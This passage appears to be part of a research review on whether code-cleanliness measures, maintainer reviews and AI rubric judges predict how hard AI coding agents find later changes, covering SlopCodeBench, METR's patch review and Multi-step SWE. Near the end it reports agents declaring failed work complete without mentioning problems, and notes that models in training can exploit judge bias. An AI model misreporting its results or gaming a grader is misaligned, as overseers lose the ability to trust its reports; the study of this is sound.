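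The usual correction is to divide a measure by the number of lines, but this doesn't remove the effect of size. A method with no decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, so a two-line method with none scores 0.5 per line, while a 40-line method with ten decisions scores only 0.28. Dividing by length replaces a bias against long methods with a bias against short ones. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) still uses this correction, profiling AI-written code by its rule violations per line.

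Chowdhury and colleagues instead used regression to estimate what each measure adds once size is accounted for. The measures they tested retained some predictive value, but the amount varied. Nesting depth, for instance, was more informative for small methods than for large ones. The study predicted how often and how heavily developers changed a method, which is only a rough guide to effort, since a method can change often simply because it does something important.

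### Do they match what agents find hard?

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on this question. Real repositories that differ in cleanliness also differ in age, language and much else, so the researchers, who work at SonarSource, built six pairs of repositories with the same external behaviour, dependencies and broad architecture. For three pairs, AI agents made a clean repository messier by copying logic, merging helper functions into the code that called them and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy repository by working through SonarQube's list of violations. The messier repository in each pair had about 4 to 53 times as many violations as the cleaner one.

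The researchers then prepared 33 tasks, most of them in places where the two sides differed strongly. The task descriptions named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, attempted every task ten times on each side, for 660 trials in all.

| | Cleaner side compared with messier side |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 91.3% against 92.1% |
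| Input tokens | 7.1% fewer |
| Output tokens | 8.5% fewer |
| Returns to files already edited | 34% fewer |

So the agent succeeded about equally often but did less work on the cleaner code. More than 90% of tests passed on both sides, which left little room for cleaner code to improve the success rate. The hidden tests also covered only the requested change. Trivedi and Schmitt did not check whether the agent had broken other tests in the repository, so messy code may have caused regressions they didn't see.

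The savings came mostly from tasks that spanned several modules, where the agent used 10.7% fewer input tokens on the cleaner version of the code. On tasks inside one dense piece of code, it used 1.8% more. In a Java library called commons-bcel, for example, the cleanup had replaced two methods of several hundred lines each with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper by name, and used 35% fewer input tokens. In Genie, a system for running data jobs, the cleanup had added helpers around the central logic but left that logic unchanged. The agent had more places to look and used 8% more tokens.

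Results varied widely between tasks. Leaving out six control tasks that cleanliness should not affect, the cleaner side used fewer input tokens on 16 tasks and more on 11, with differences from −47% to +44%. Even among ten identical runs, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. The average difference also depended heavily on the repository. The researchers re-examined four of the pairs to rule out an effect of comments. Originally, the cleaner side had used 29% fewer tokens in one of these pairs and slightly more in the other three. Once the comments on both sides were similar, it used fewer in three of the four, though with only five runs per task on each side.

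SonarSource sells SonarQube, which defined "clean" in this experiment and guided all three cleanups. Schmitt, Sarkar and Trivedi acknowledge in a company post, *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage*, that this was not a third-party study. They also write that agents reached their first edit sooner on the cleaner side of every pair. The paper's figures contradict this, because in one pair the agent took 17.5% more messages to reach its first edit on the cleaner side. The finding that agents returned to edited files less often on the cleaner side is better supported, since it held in all six pairs.

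In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) compared the risk of breaking code in programs with a CodeHealth of at least 9 and in programs with lower scores. They asked AI models to refactor 5,000 short Python programs, which means improving their structure without changing what they do, and then ran each program's tests.

| Model | Broken, healthy programs | Broken, other programs |
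|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% |

All five of the mid-sized open models tested, including the two in the table, broke healthy programs significantly less often. The differences for the two Claude set-ups were not statistically significant, but these set-ups worked on only 1,000 programs and their relative reductions were about as large as those of the smaller models, so the comparison may have missed a real effect. Claude Code's failure rate was also low partly because it often just renamed variables and tidied the formatting, which rarely breaks anything. All of these models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

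CodeHealth was poor at predicting which individual refactorings would fail. Even combined with program length and the model's uncertainty, it ranked a failed refactoring and a successful one in the right order only about 55% of the time. The programs were 60- to 120-line solutions to programming contest problems, which their writers had no reason to make maintainable. CodeScene's commercial interest is a concern for this study too.

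Size confounds these measures for agents as much as for people. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, each additional point of CodeHealth went with 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. But the median file had 2,146 lines in the lowest category and 128 in the healthy one, and no clear association with CodeHealth remained for any of the three models after adjusting for file length. The researchers argue that length is part of the problem the score measures, because untangling a large file usually means splitting it up. That is reasonable, but a line count would have predicted token use in these reviews about as well. Duplication did not predict how many tokens an agent needed to fix the code.

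*Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues, 2026) found that Java and C++ files with low CodeHealth contained more tokens than healthier files with a similar line count, so a model has more to process. The difference disappeared in Python.

### Using a score without over-reading it

Static measures are best supported as estimates of how much work it takes to read and navigate code. They are more reliable within one project than across projects, because the language, conventions and kind of work stay roughly the same. A team can use them to see whether its files are becoming longer and more tangled, or to choose between two versions of the same module. Some benchmarks use them similarly. For example, SlopCodeBench tracks how verbose and poorly structured code becomes as agents keep extending it.

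Agents can also improve a score when they can see it. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), agents guided by CodeHealth raised the score while keeping the tests passing more often than agents without it, by 21 to 26 percentage points, with a small loss of correctness. This is useful for getting an agent to do more than rename variables. But the experiment used CodeHealth both to guide the agents and as part of the definition of success, so it can't show that the code became easier to change.

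The evidence that these measures predict future success is much weaker. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* found that none of the static properties it examined predicted when an agent's code would hinder the next task. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) likewise found that traditional static measures generally did not explain the differences it observed in later work.

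One reason is that the score doesn't depend on which change is requested next. The copied shipping rules have a cyclomatic complexity of 7, but it takes three edits to add Norway and only one to change the express rates.

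## Judgement by project maintainers and by AI reviewers

People who run a project often know which changes are likely to come next. A reviewer who has heard that the shop is expanding into Scandinavia can ask for the table of rates before accepting the patch. Code review is partly an expert's forecast of how much extra work a patch will cause later. A review takes minutes, while waiting to observe that work can take months, so reviews could supply a reward or a benchmark score if reviewers are consistent and their forecasts are accurate.

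### What maintainers think of patches that pass the tests

In open-source projects, the maintainers decide which patches to merge into the project's main code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares their decisions with the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, hired four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Most of the patches had passed the hidden tests, and METR did not tell the maintainers who had written them. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

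The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated the shortfall as noise in the review process and divided every acceptance rate by 68% to correct for it. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its scaled score is 50%. METR counted patches that failed the hidden tests as rejected.

On average, scaled acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, and unscaled acceptance was 34.9 points below it. Together, these figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had its work accepted on about 23%, or 33% after scaling.

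The scaling is the least certain part. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches from their own projects, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too wide. But the gap would disappear only if the true baseline were about 39%, so there is good evidence that the gap exists.

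Maintainability accounts for only part of the gap. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The proportion of each kind of failure varied by model. Claude 4 Opus's patches were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models.

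METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. SWE-bench has few long tasks, so the exact values depend on extrapolation, but METR considers the large gap between them robust. METR has only weak evidence that maintainer acceptance improved more slowly than test scores, and the difference in the rate of improvement is no longer significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best at their release.

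The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

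The gap was 18 points in scikit-learn and 43 in pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the difference could reflect that person's strictness or the project's standards. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them, so the study doesn't show how often two maintainers agree on the same patch. Much of the disagreement over human patches seems to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of those patches at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

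All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Two newer benchmarks, SWE Atlas and FrontierCode, cover more recent models. In both, experts write down their standards in advance and an AI judge does part of the grading.

### Turning a review into a checklist

A rubric is a checklist for one task, and the judge is a language model that decides whether a patch meets each item. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* includes a track of 70 refactoring tasks. In one of them, the agent has to move the code that deletes a customer's domain out of a web controller and into its own function. The rubric includes these checks, in shortened form:

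- The new function exists in the right file.
- The controller calls it.
- The controller no longer contains the four imports it has stopped using.
- The patch has not simply removed the deletion feature.

The tests would not notice leftover imports, but someone reading the file later might wonder what they are for.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues) describes a benchmark that grades refactoring tasks with tests and a checklist of about 17 items on average. Three experts audit each task, and the researchers remove items that at least two of them consider invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, answers yes or no to one item at a time and is told not to consider whether the item is desirable. The agent resolves the task only if its code passes all the tests and every must-have item. Items on documentation are optional.

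Judged by tests alone, every model would have passed about 60 to 80% of the refactoring tasks. The share of tasks on which a model met all the must-have items was roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower. A common failure was to create the new shared code but leave the old version in place. The program still works, but the project now has two copies of the same logic. Models are improving quickly at this. On a subset of 30 tasks, the score rose from under 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 45% for Opus 4.7, released eight months later. On the full set, Scale AI lists Claude Fable 5 at 54.8%, give or take 6.8 points.

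FrontierCode tests coding agents on tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). It comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The maintainers divided the grading criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a patch, and less serious items. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets the weighted share of the items it passes. Programs check what they can, for example by running the agent's new tests on the old code, where the tests should fail if they detect the problem. An AI judge assesses qualities such as readability and design.

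One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that handles all of a program's warnings. The maintainer wants a warning of several lines to go through it as a whole:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n"
              << "Make a backup first.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n";
std::cerr << "Make a backup first.\n";
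```

Both versions print the same text to the same place, because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages. If the project later sends its warnings to a log file, the second version will put half the message in the file and leave the other half on the screen. The maintainer required the first version before the change could be merged.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 scores 17.7%. A patch that clears every blocker can score at most 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared all of them in at least 45.5% of its runs. The overall score doesn't separate incorrect code from poorly designed code, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall concerns maintainability. The new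 criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place, are mainly about correctness.

Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop answers from leaking, which also prevents outsiders from examining the rubrics. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it is not an independent replication. Ordinary review also seems to miss problems. In 80% of the new version's tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project originally merged, and Cognition says its audits often found subtle edge cases in the originals.

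### When an AI model writes the rubric

Forty hours of a maintainer's time per task is far too much for training on thousands of tasks. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an AI agent write the rubrics instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets the issue and up to 30 turns to explore the repository, without access to the hidden tests or the human solution. It then writes items in four groups: whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether they do what the issue asks, whether the patch avoids cheating and unnecessary disruption, and whether the code should run correctly. Each item has a weight w from 1 to 3. GPT-5 reads the patch without running it and gives each item a mark s of 1 or 0. The score is

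S = (sum of w × s) / (sum of w)

Suppose the task is to add Norway to the shipping function, and the rubric has four items: correct Norwegian prices (weight 3), existing tests left alone (3), Norway's rate stated only once (2), and the function's name unchanged (1). The table meets all four and scores 1. The copied rules miss the third and score 7/9, or 0.78. A training algorithm that compares rollouts would now favor the table, but only because the judge applies the rubric author's forecast that the rate will matter later.

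Access to the code makes the rubric items more specific. Without access, Sonnet 4.5 wrote items about changing the right part of a parser, but with access it could name the class and the missing method. The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to choose among 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. With the small model Qwen3-Coder, the attempt with the highest rubric score passed the hidden tests 54.2% of the time, compared with 39.6% for a random attempt and 50.2% for the best alternative method. Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents and grading a patch about 0.3 cents.

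This is good evidence that the rubrics help find correct patches. For maintainability, the more relevant cases are patches that pass the tests but get a low rubric score. In a sample of 100 tasks, 54% of the rubrics' objections to such patches were useful, for example that the patch had missed the underlying cause of a bug. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. GPT-5 both assigned the original grades and classified the objections, so people need to check even the 54% figure. Using objections like the other 46% in a reward would teach a model arbitrary preferences.

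Rubrics can also penalise useful cleanup. Raghavendra and colleagues' rubrics reward small, local edits and discourage broad refactoring. If the shipping function already contains the copied rules, an agent that replaces them with a table while adding Norway makes a larger patch than one that adds Norway to each copy. The larger patch may well save work later, but the rubric could score it lower. FrontierCode's limits on patch size carry the same risk, although a maintainer sets those limits for each task.

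### Agreement with people, and bias

To check an AI judge, researchers ask people to grade the same items and compare the answers. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the SWE Atlas paper, Raghavendra and colleagues used 200 gradings from all three of the benchmark's tracks to measure how well AI judges agreed with people. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88 for Opus 4.5, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. If a person and a judge each answered yes to 70% of items, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and a kappa of 0.88 would mean they agreed on about 95%. In a separate check, Opus 4.5 gave the same answer in all five repeats for 99.2% of items.

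Even with high agreement on single items, the verdict on the whole patch can be unreliable. If a task has 15 must-have items and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, a flawless patch passes only 46% of the time (0.95^15). The real rate of wrongly failed patches is probably lower, because mistakes are likely to cluster on a few ambiguous items and the experts had to supply a reference solution that passes all the checks.

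For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues report no figure for agreement between the AI judge and maintainers, but they do describe careful checks of the rubrics. Each rubric's author tries to get a deliberately bad solution to pass, then tries to get a valid but unusual one to fail, and also writes four solutions meant to earn different scores. The announcement reports 81% fewer errors than other benchmarks, but applies that figure to wrongly accepted patches in one place and to all misclassifications in another.

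AI judges also have biases that average agreement can hide. They tend to favor longer answers and answers written by themselves or similar models, and the order of two answers can affect which one they prefer. In code, a preference for length could reward unnecessary comments and checks for errors that cannot happen. Narrow yes-or-no questions leave less room for this bias than asking for an overall score. An agent's account of its work can also sway judges, so in the Agentic Rubrics experiments Raghavendra and colleagues showed the judge only the task, the rubric and the final patch.

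Favoritism towards similar models is harder to rule out in SWE Atlas, where a Claude model grades other Claude models. Opus 4.5 agreed best with people, but a single agreement score (kappa) can't show whether its few mistakes tended to favor Claude models. A simple check would be to regrade all the patches with a judge from another company. Even a small bias matters in training, because the model being trained can learn to exploit it, whether the bias is in an AI judge or in a reward model trained on judgements of readability and maintainability.

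### Does approval predict cheaper maintenance?

An AI judge's agreement with people shows that it applies a checklist much as a person would, but the checklist itself may be a poor predictor of how much work later changes will take. The METR, Cognition and Scale AI projects did not measure that work in accepted and rejected code.

There is good reason to expect some connection, since maintainers have dealt with leftover copies of old logic and similar problems in their own projects. But they also have to guess at future requests, and the people in the Dutch customs study failed to foresee most of theirs. Some of the maintainers' objections may also reflect habits that help human readers but make little difference to an agent.

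The question is hard to answer from ordinary project records because a rejected patch never becomes part of the project. Accepted patches often change during review, so their later history is weak evidence about the version the reviewer first objected to.

A direct test would apply an accepted and a rejected patch for the same issue to separate copies of the repository, then request the same later changes to both. METR's collection would be a natural starting point because it contains maintainers' verdicts on several working patches for each of many issues. But the human patches for these tasks change only about 17 lines on average, so the later differences would probably be small, and detecting them would take many follow-up changes.

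## Multi-session tasks in which an agent extends its own code

In a multi-session task, the agent receives a series of requests and starts each session from the code it left at the end of the previous one. Design has more influence here than in a 17-line patch, which rarely decides how the rest of a project develops. For example, an agent that copies a rule in the first session has to deal with the copies in every later session.

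### How SlopCodeBench works

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight requests called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program. At each later one, it gets a new specification and the code it has written so far, but no record of the earlier conversation. If it had a good reason for an odd design, that reason is available later only if the agent wrote it down.

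The specification covers only the program's external behavior, such as its command-line options and output format. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures. The tests, which the agent never sees, also use only the program's external interface, so they avoid the fault OpenAI found in the pylint task, where the tests required a function with one particular name.

One of the problems, `code_search`, asks for a program that searches source code:

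1. Search Python files for an exact text or a regular expression (a pattern for text), and print the position of every match.
2. Support JavaScript and C++ as well, and let each search rule name the languages it applies to.
3. Search by the structure of the code. A pattern such as `print($X)` should match `print(total)` and record that `$X` stands for `total`.
4. Add rules that select particular kinds of code element, and correct the matches automatically.
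5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

A short loop over lines of text is enough for the first checkpoint. If the agent hard-codes Python into that loop, it has to restructure the loop at checkpoint 2 and probably again at checkpoint 5. Putting everything specific to a language behind a common interface makes each new language a small addition. Checkpoint 3 requires a larger change if the program is built entirely around text search, which can't find code structure reliably, so the core has to be replaced. In one solution, one function had grown to 117 lines by checkpoint 5, with a branch for every kind of rule.

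Unlike the agent, the problem writers know the later requests in advance. They chose requests that put pressure on design decisions, and they dropped candidate problems that leading agents could solve in one go. The benchmark is therefore a stress test, and its low scores are weak evidence of how often agents fail at ordinary maintenance, which contains more small fixes.

### Two scores for the state of the code

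Alongside the tests, Orlanski and colleagues compute two static measures after every checkpoint. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function f first gets a "mass":

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines in f)

CC is the function's cyclomatic complexity. Erosion is then

erosion = (total mass of the functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

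Take a small search program with three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| `load_rules` | 6 | 36 | 6 × 6 = 36 |
| `find_matches` | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

Only `find_matches` is above the cutoff, so erosion is 120 / 176 = 0.68. If the agent adds the next feature as another branch in `find_matches`, erosion rises. Erosion falls to 0 if the agent splits `find_matches` into several functions, each with a complexity of 10 or less, or if it removes two decisions from the function, which brings its complexity to exactly 10. Jumps like this make the score unreliable for small programs, but they matter less in a program with dozens of functions.

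Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded:

verbosity = (lines that match a rule for wasteful code, or duplicate other code, or both) / (all lines)

A set of 137 search rules identifies wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that match a rule or are duplicates. If 30 lines of a 200-line program match a rule, 50 are duplicates and 10 are both, verbosity is (30 + 50 − 10) / 200 = 0.35.

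### Results over the checkpoints

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved all the checkpoints of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196) under the strict standard, which requires the program to pass every test for the new checkpoint and all earlier ones. It solved 28.1% when only the tests for the new checkpoint counted, and 66.8% when only the tests for the main features in the specification counted. So the agent usually built the main features in the specification but then failed on a detail. Under the strict standard, an edge case missed at checkpoint 1 also makes the agent fail every later checkpoint until it happens to fix the mistake, which it has to do without seeing a failing test.

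Meanwhile, the code became more tangled and repetitive. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The cyclomatic complexity of a program's most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69 on average. Almost all of the extra verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of lines matching the rules for wasteful code barely changed.

A program by Claude Opus 4.7 for a problem called `forge` shows how this happens. At the first checkpoint, its `main` function had 38 lines and left the reading of command-line options to a standard library. By the eighth it had 240 lines and read the options itself, with two branches for each of seven options. The pair for the option `--role` looks roughly like this:

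```python
elif tok == "--role":
    role = argv[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif tok.startswith("--role="):
    role = tok[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
```

A helper function could have handled all seven. In the blog post *agent copy pasta*, Orlanski attributes such cases to laziness, saying that agents tend not to refactor when a problem grows, even where refactoring would be appropriate.

The post uses an earlier version of the benchmark with 20 problems and 93 checkpoints, and people still cite its numbers. Clauday's *SlopCodeBench*, for instance, reports a best solve rate of 17.2% among 11 models, with erosion rising in 80% of runs and verbosity in 89.8%. The problems and models have changed since, so the lower figures in the current version do not indicate a trend.

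### Is human code any better?

To find out what is normal, Orlanski and colleagues computed the same scores for 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 changes from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rises over time | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
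| Verbosity rises over time | 75.5% of runs | 68% of projects |

The difference in level is large and hardly depends on how popular the human projects are. But the agents wrote small new tools to a demanding specification, while the human projects include libraries with up to two million lines. The researchers also wrote the rules for wasteful code with agents' habits in mind, so the rules would have caught fewer habits peculiar to people. That can't explain the gap in erosion, which is measured without those rules.

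The evidence that agents' code gets worse faster is weaker. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in the human projects, but the steps differ in size. An agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a substantial feature to a small program, while a step in a human project is the gap between two sampled changes to an often large codebase, where even a terrible new function barely changes the average. And verbosity rises in human projects nearly as often as in agents' programs.

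A high score can also result from a reasonable design choice. The machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.451, above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. A change to one model then can't break the others, although a change to all of them takes more edits.

### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would make agents' code less tangled. They compared their plain prompt, which only tells the agent to satisfy the specification, with two others. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, including oversized functions, heavy nesting and unnecessary error checks. The "plan-first" prompt asks for a plan, then a simple solution, then a cleanup.

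| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
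| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, erosion was 34 to 57% lower and verbosity about 27 to 34% lower. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as at most a third, which is too low for erosion. GPT 5.5's erosion was below the human average with this prompt. Much of the erosion and verbosity in the main results therefore reflects what the agents were told to do, and a team can avoid much of it with a page of instructions.

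In most cases the code started out better but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The solve rates did not improve. GPT 5.5 solved 29 checkpoints with the plain prompt, 18 with the anti-slop prompt and 16 with the plan-first prompt. There was only one run per prompt, and checkpoints of the same problem tend to fail together, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

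### Current models

All of these models are now out of date. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) ran SlopCodeBench on 13 models available in October. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average erosion, 0.33, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 0.35 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 0.36. The stronger open-weight models scored between 0.38 and 0.42. Gpt-oss-120b and two small Gemma 4 models had the highest erosion, 0.56 to 0.57.

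The leading models therefore score at about the human average of 0.34, far below the 0.70 to 0.76 of the Claude models in the original study. But the two sets of figures may not be fully comparable. In Kadam's runs, even the small Gemma models, which solve very few agent tasks, did better than Claude Opus 4.7 did in the original. One possible reason is that a weak agent writes less code or crashes before the later checkpoints, and the erosion score leaves out checkpoints with no code to measure.

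The ranking within Kadam's study is more trustworthy. Models that solve more tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of feature requests for existing projects, also write less eroded code. The correlation between tasks solved and erosion is −0.97, or about −0.90 without the three weakest models. General progress in coding seems to be reducing erosion without training specifically for that. But Kadam gives only the average for each model, so it is still unclear whether the code of current models gets worse as they extend it.

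### Longer steps in Multi-step SWE

SlopCodeBench programs are small enough for an agent to finish a checkpoint in minutes. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), published in November, introduces a benchmark with much larger requests. It has 574 steps, arranged in 69 chains of 5 to 15. The agent gets two to four hours for each step. About half the chains begin with an existing open-source project, and the rest start from nothing or a bare skeleton. The requests follow real sequences, such as successive versions of a language, a protocol or a web framework.

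In one chain, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then upgrades it from Lua 5.1 to 5.5. Through version 5.2, Lua had a single number type, and `10 / 2` printed `5`. Version 5.3 distinguishes whole numbers from decimals, and the same division prints `5.0`. An interpreter that stores every number the same way can't make this distinction, so the change affects arithmetic, printing and everything else that handles numbers. The upgrade takes more work if the agent's code assumes a single number type in many places.

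Unlike SlopCodeBench, the benchmark often provides public tests that the agent can run, and most chains ask it to keep a handover note for later steps. The final grading uses mostly hidden tests and usually rechecks earlier behaviour. An attempt counts as solved only if every step passes.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 18.5% of its attempts (95% confidence interval 11.6 to 25.7%), followed closely by Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.8%. With four attempts per chain, Opus 5.5 solved 31.9% of the chains at least once. Of the 69 chains, 38 were not solved by any of the nine models. Opus 5.5 did better on individual steps, passing 56.8% of them.

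These totals mix several abilities. In eighteen of the chains, the agent must make a library faster without changing its output, and a step passes only if the code runs faster than a reference solution. In 88.2% of the failed steps in those chains, the output was correct but the code was too slow. The version upgrades are a better test of whether an agent can keep changing its own work. They were the hardest of the four kinds of chain, and only 2.9% of attempts at them succeeded across all models.

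### Smaller tests with prepared changes

Two other benchmarks use a more controlled setup instead of a long chain. *MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces MaintainBench, which pairs short programming problems with prepared changes in requirements. A model writes a program for the original requirement, and the benchmark then measures whether the program can be adapted to the changed requirement and how much of it has to be rewritten. The paper also proposes a method, itself called MaintainCoder, in which several AI agents plan a program's structure before any code is written.

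The shipping function could be a problem of this kind, with Norway as the prepared change. Every program faces the same change, so the results are easy to compare, and there is no long history in which bugs can accumulate. But structure can matter only a little in a short program, and the result of one change is weak evidence of how easy the tenth would be.

NITR (short for Needle in the Repo) uses small codebases in which each request tests a single design decision. Suppose a shop's code already has a table of delivery rates by country, and the request is to show a delivery estimate on the product page. An agent can read the rates from the table or write them out again, and both give the right estimate. NITR checks the code's structure as well as its behaviour, so a failure points to a specific weakness. The structural checks depend on what the benchmark's designers consider good structure,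 much like a reviewer's rubric, and they don't measure the problems that weaker structure causes later.

### Why scores fall along a chain

Agents do worse towards the end of a chain in both SlopCodeBench and Multi-step SWE. This may be because their own badly structured code makes later changes harder, because the later requests are harder in themselves, or because the agent is carrying bugs from earlier steps in code that is otherwise well organised. A single chain isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

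Part of the fall occurs because the chance of having passed every step shrinks with each added step, even if the agent does equally well on each one. An agent with a constant 80% chance of passing each step would pass all of the first five only 33% of the time. In Multi-step SWE, the share of attempts that had passed every step so far dropped from 34.9% in the first fifth of a chain to 9.0% in the last. The share of individual steps passed fell much less, from 40.7% to 27.8%, but this compounding doesn't explain that decline.

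Zeng and colleagues also report that agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. This looks like strong evidence that failures carry over. But some chains are also harder than others, and that alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose agents have a 75% chance of passing any step in 40% of the chains and a 5% chance in the other 60%, and that no step has any effect on the next:

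chance of passing after a success = (0.4 × 0.75² + 0.6 × 0.05²) / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 69%

chance of passing after a failure = (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 15%

These are almost exactly the observed figures. Failures very probably carry over to some extent, because most steps repeat earlier tests, but the two percentages aren't enough to determine how much.

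In at least one chain, the difficulty of the steps clearly affects how many attempts pass. In that chain, the agent implements the Ethereum virtual machine, the part of the blockchain that runs programs, and updates it through 14 versions of the rules. Of 36 attempts, between 13 and 16 passed each of the first seven steps, but only 6, 3 and 6 passed the last three. Those last steps introduce new kinds of transaction and difficult cryptography, which would be hard in any codebase. At least three attempts recovered from a failure, passing the final step after failing the one before it.

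Agents also inherit bugs. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 chains of bug fixes, describes cases in which an agent edits more files than a fix requires. When a later bug involves the same files, an otherwise correct fix no longer has the expected effect. Zeng and colleagues give an example from a chain about a library for 3D point data. The agent noticed that the program returned "not a number" where the documentation specifies 0, but it accepted this because the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

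Many other failures had little to do with the state of the code. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway. Only 12% of failed steps came close to the time limit. One agent passed all the public tests for a web-page layout program but had misunderstood how to size certain elements. The public tests contained two cases of that kind, while the hidden tests contained 22. Cleaner code probably would not have prevented this failure, but better checking would have.

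### Starting from a clean reference

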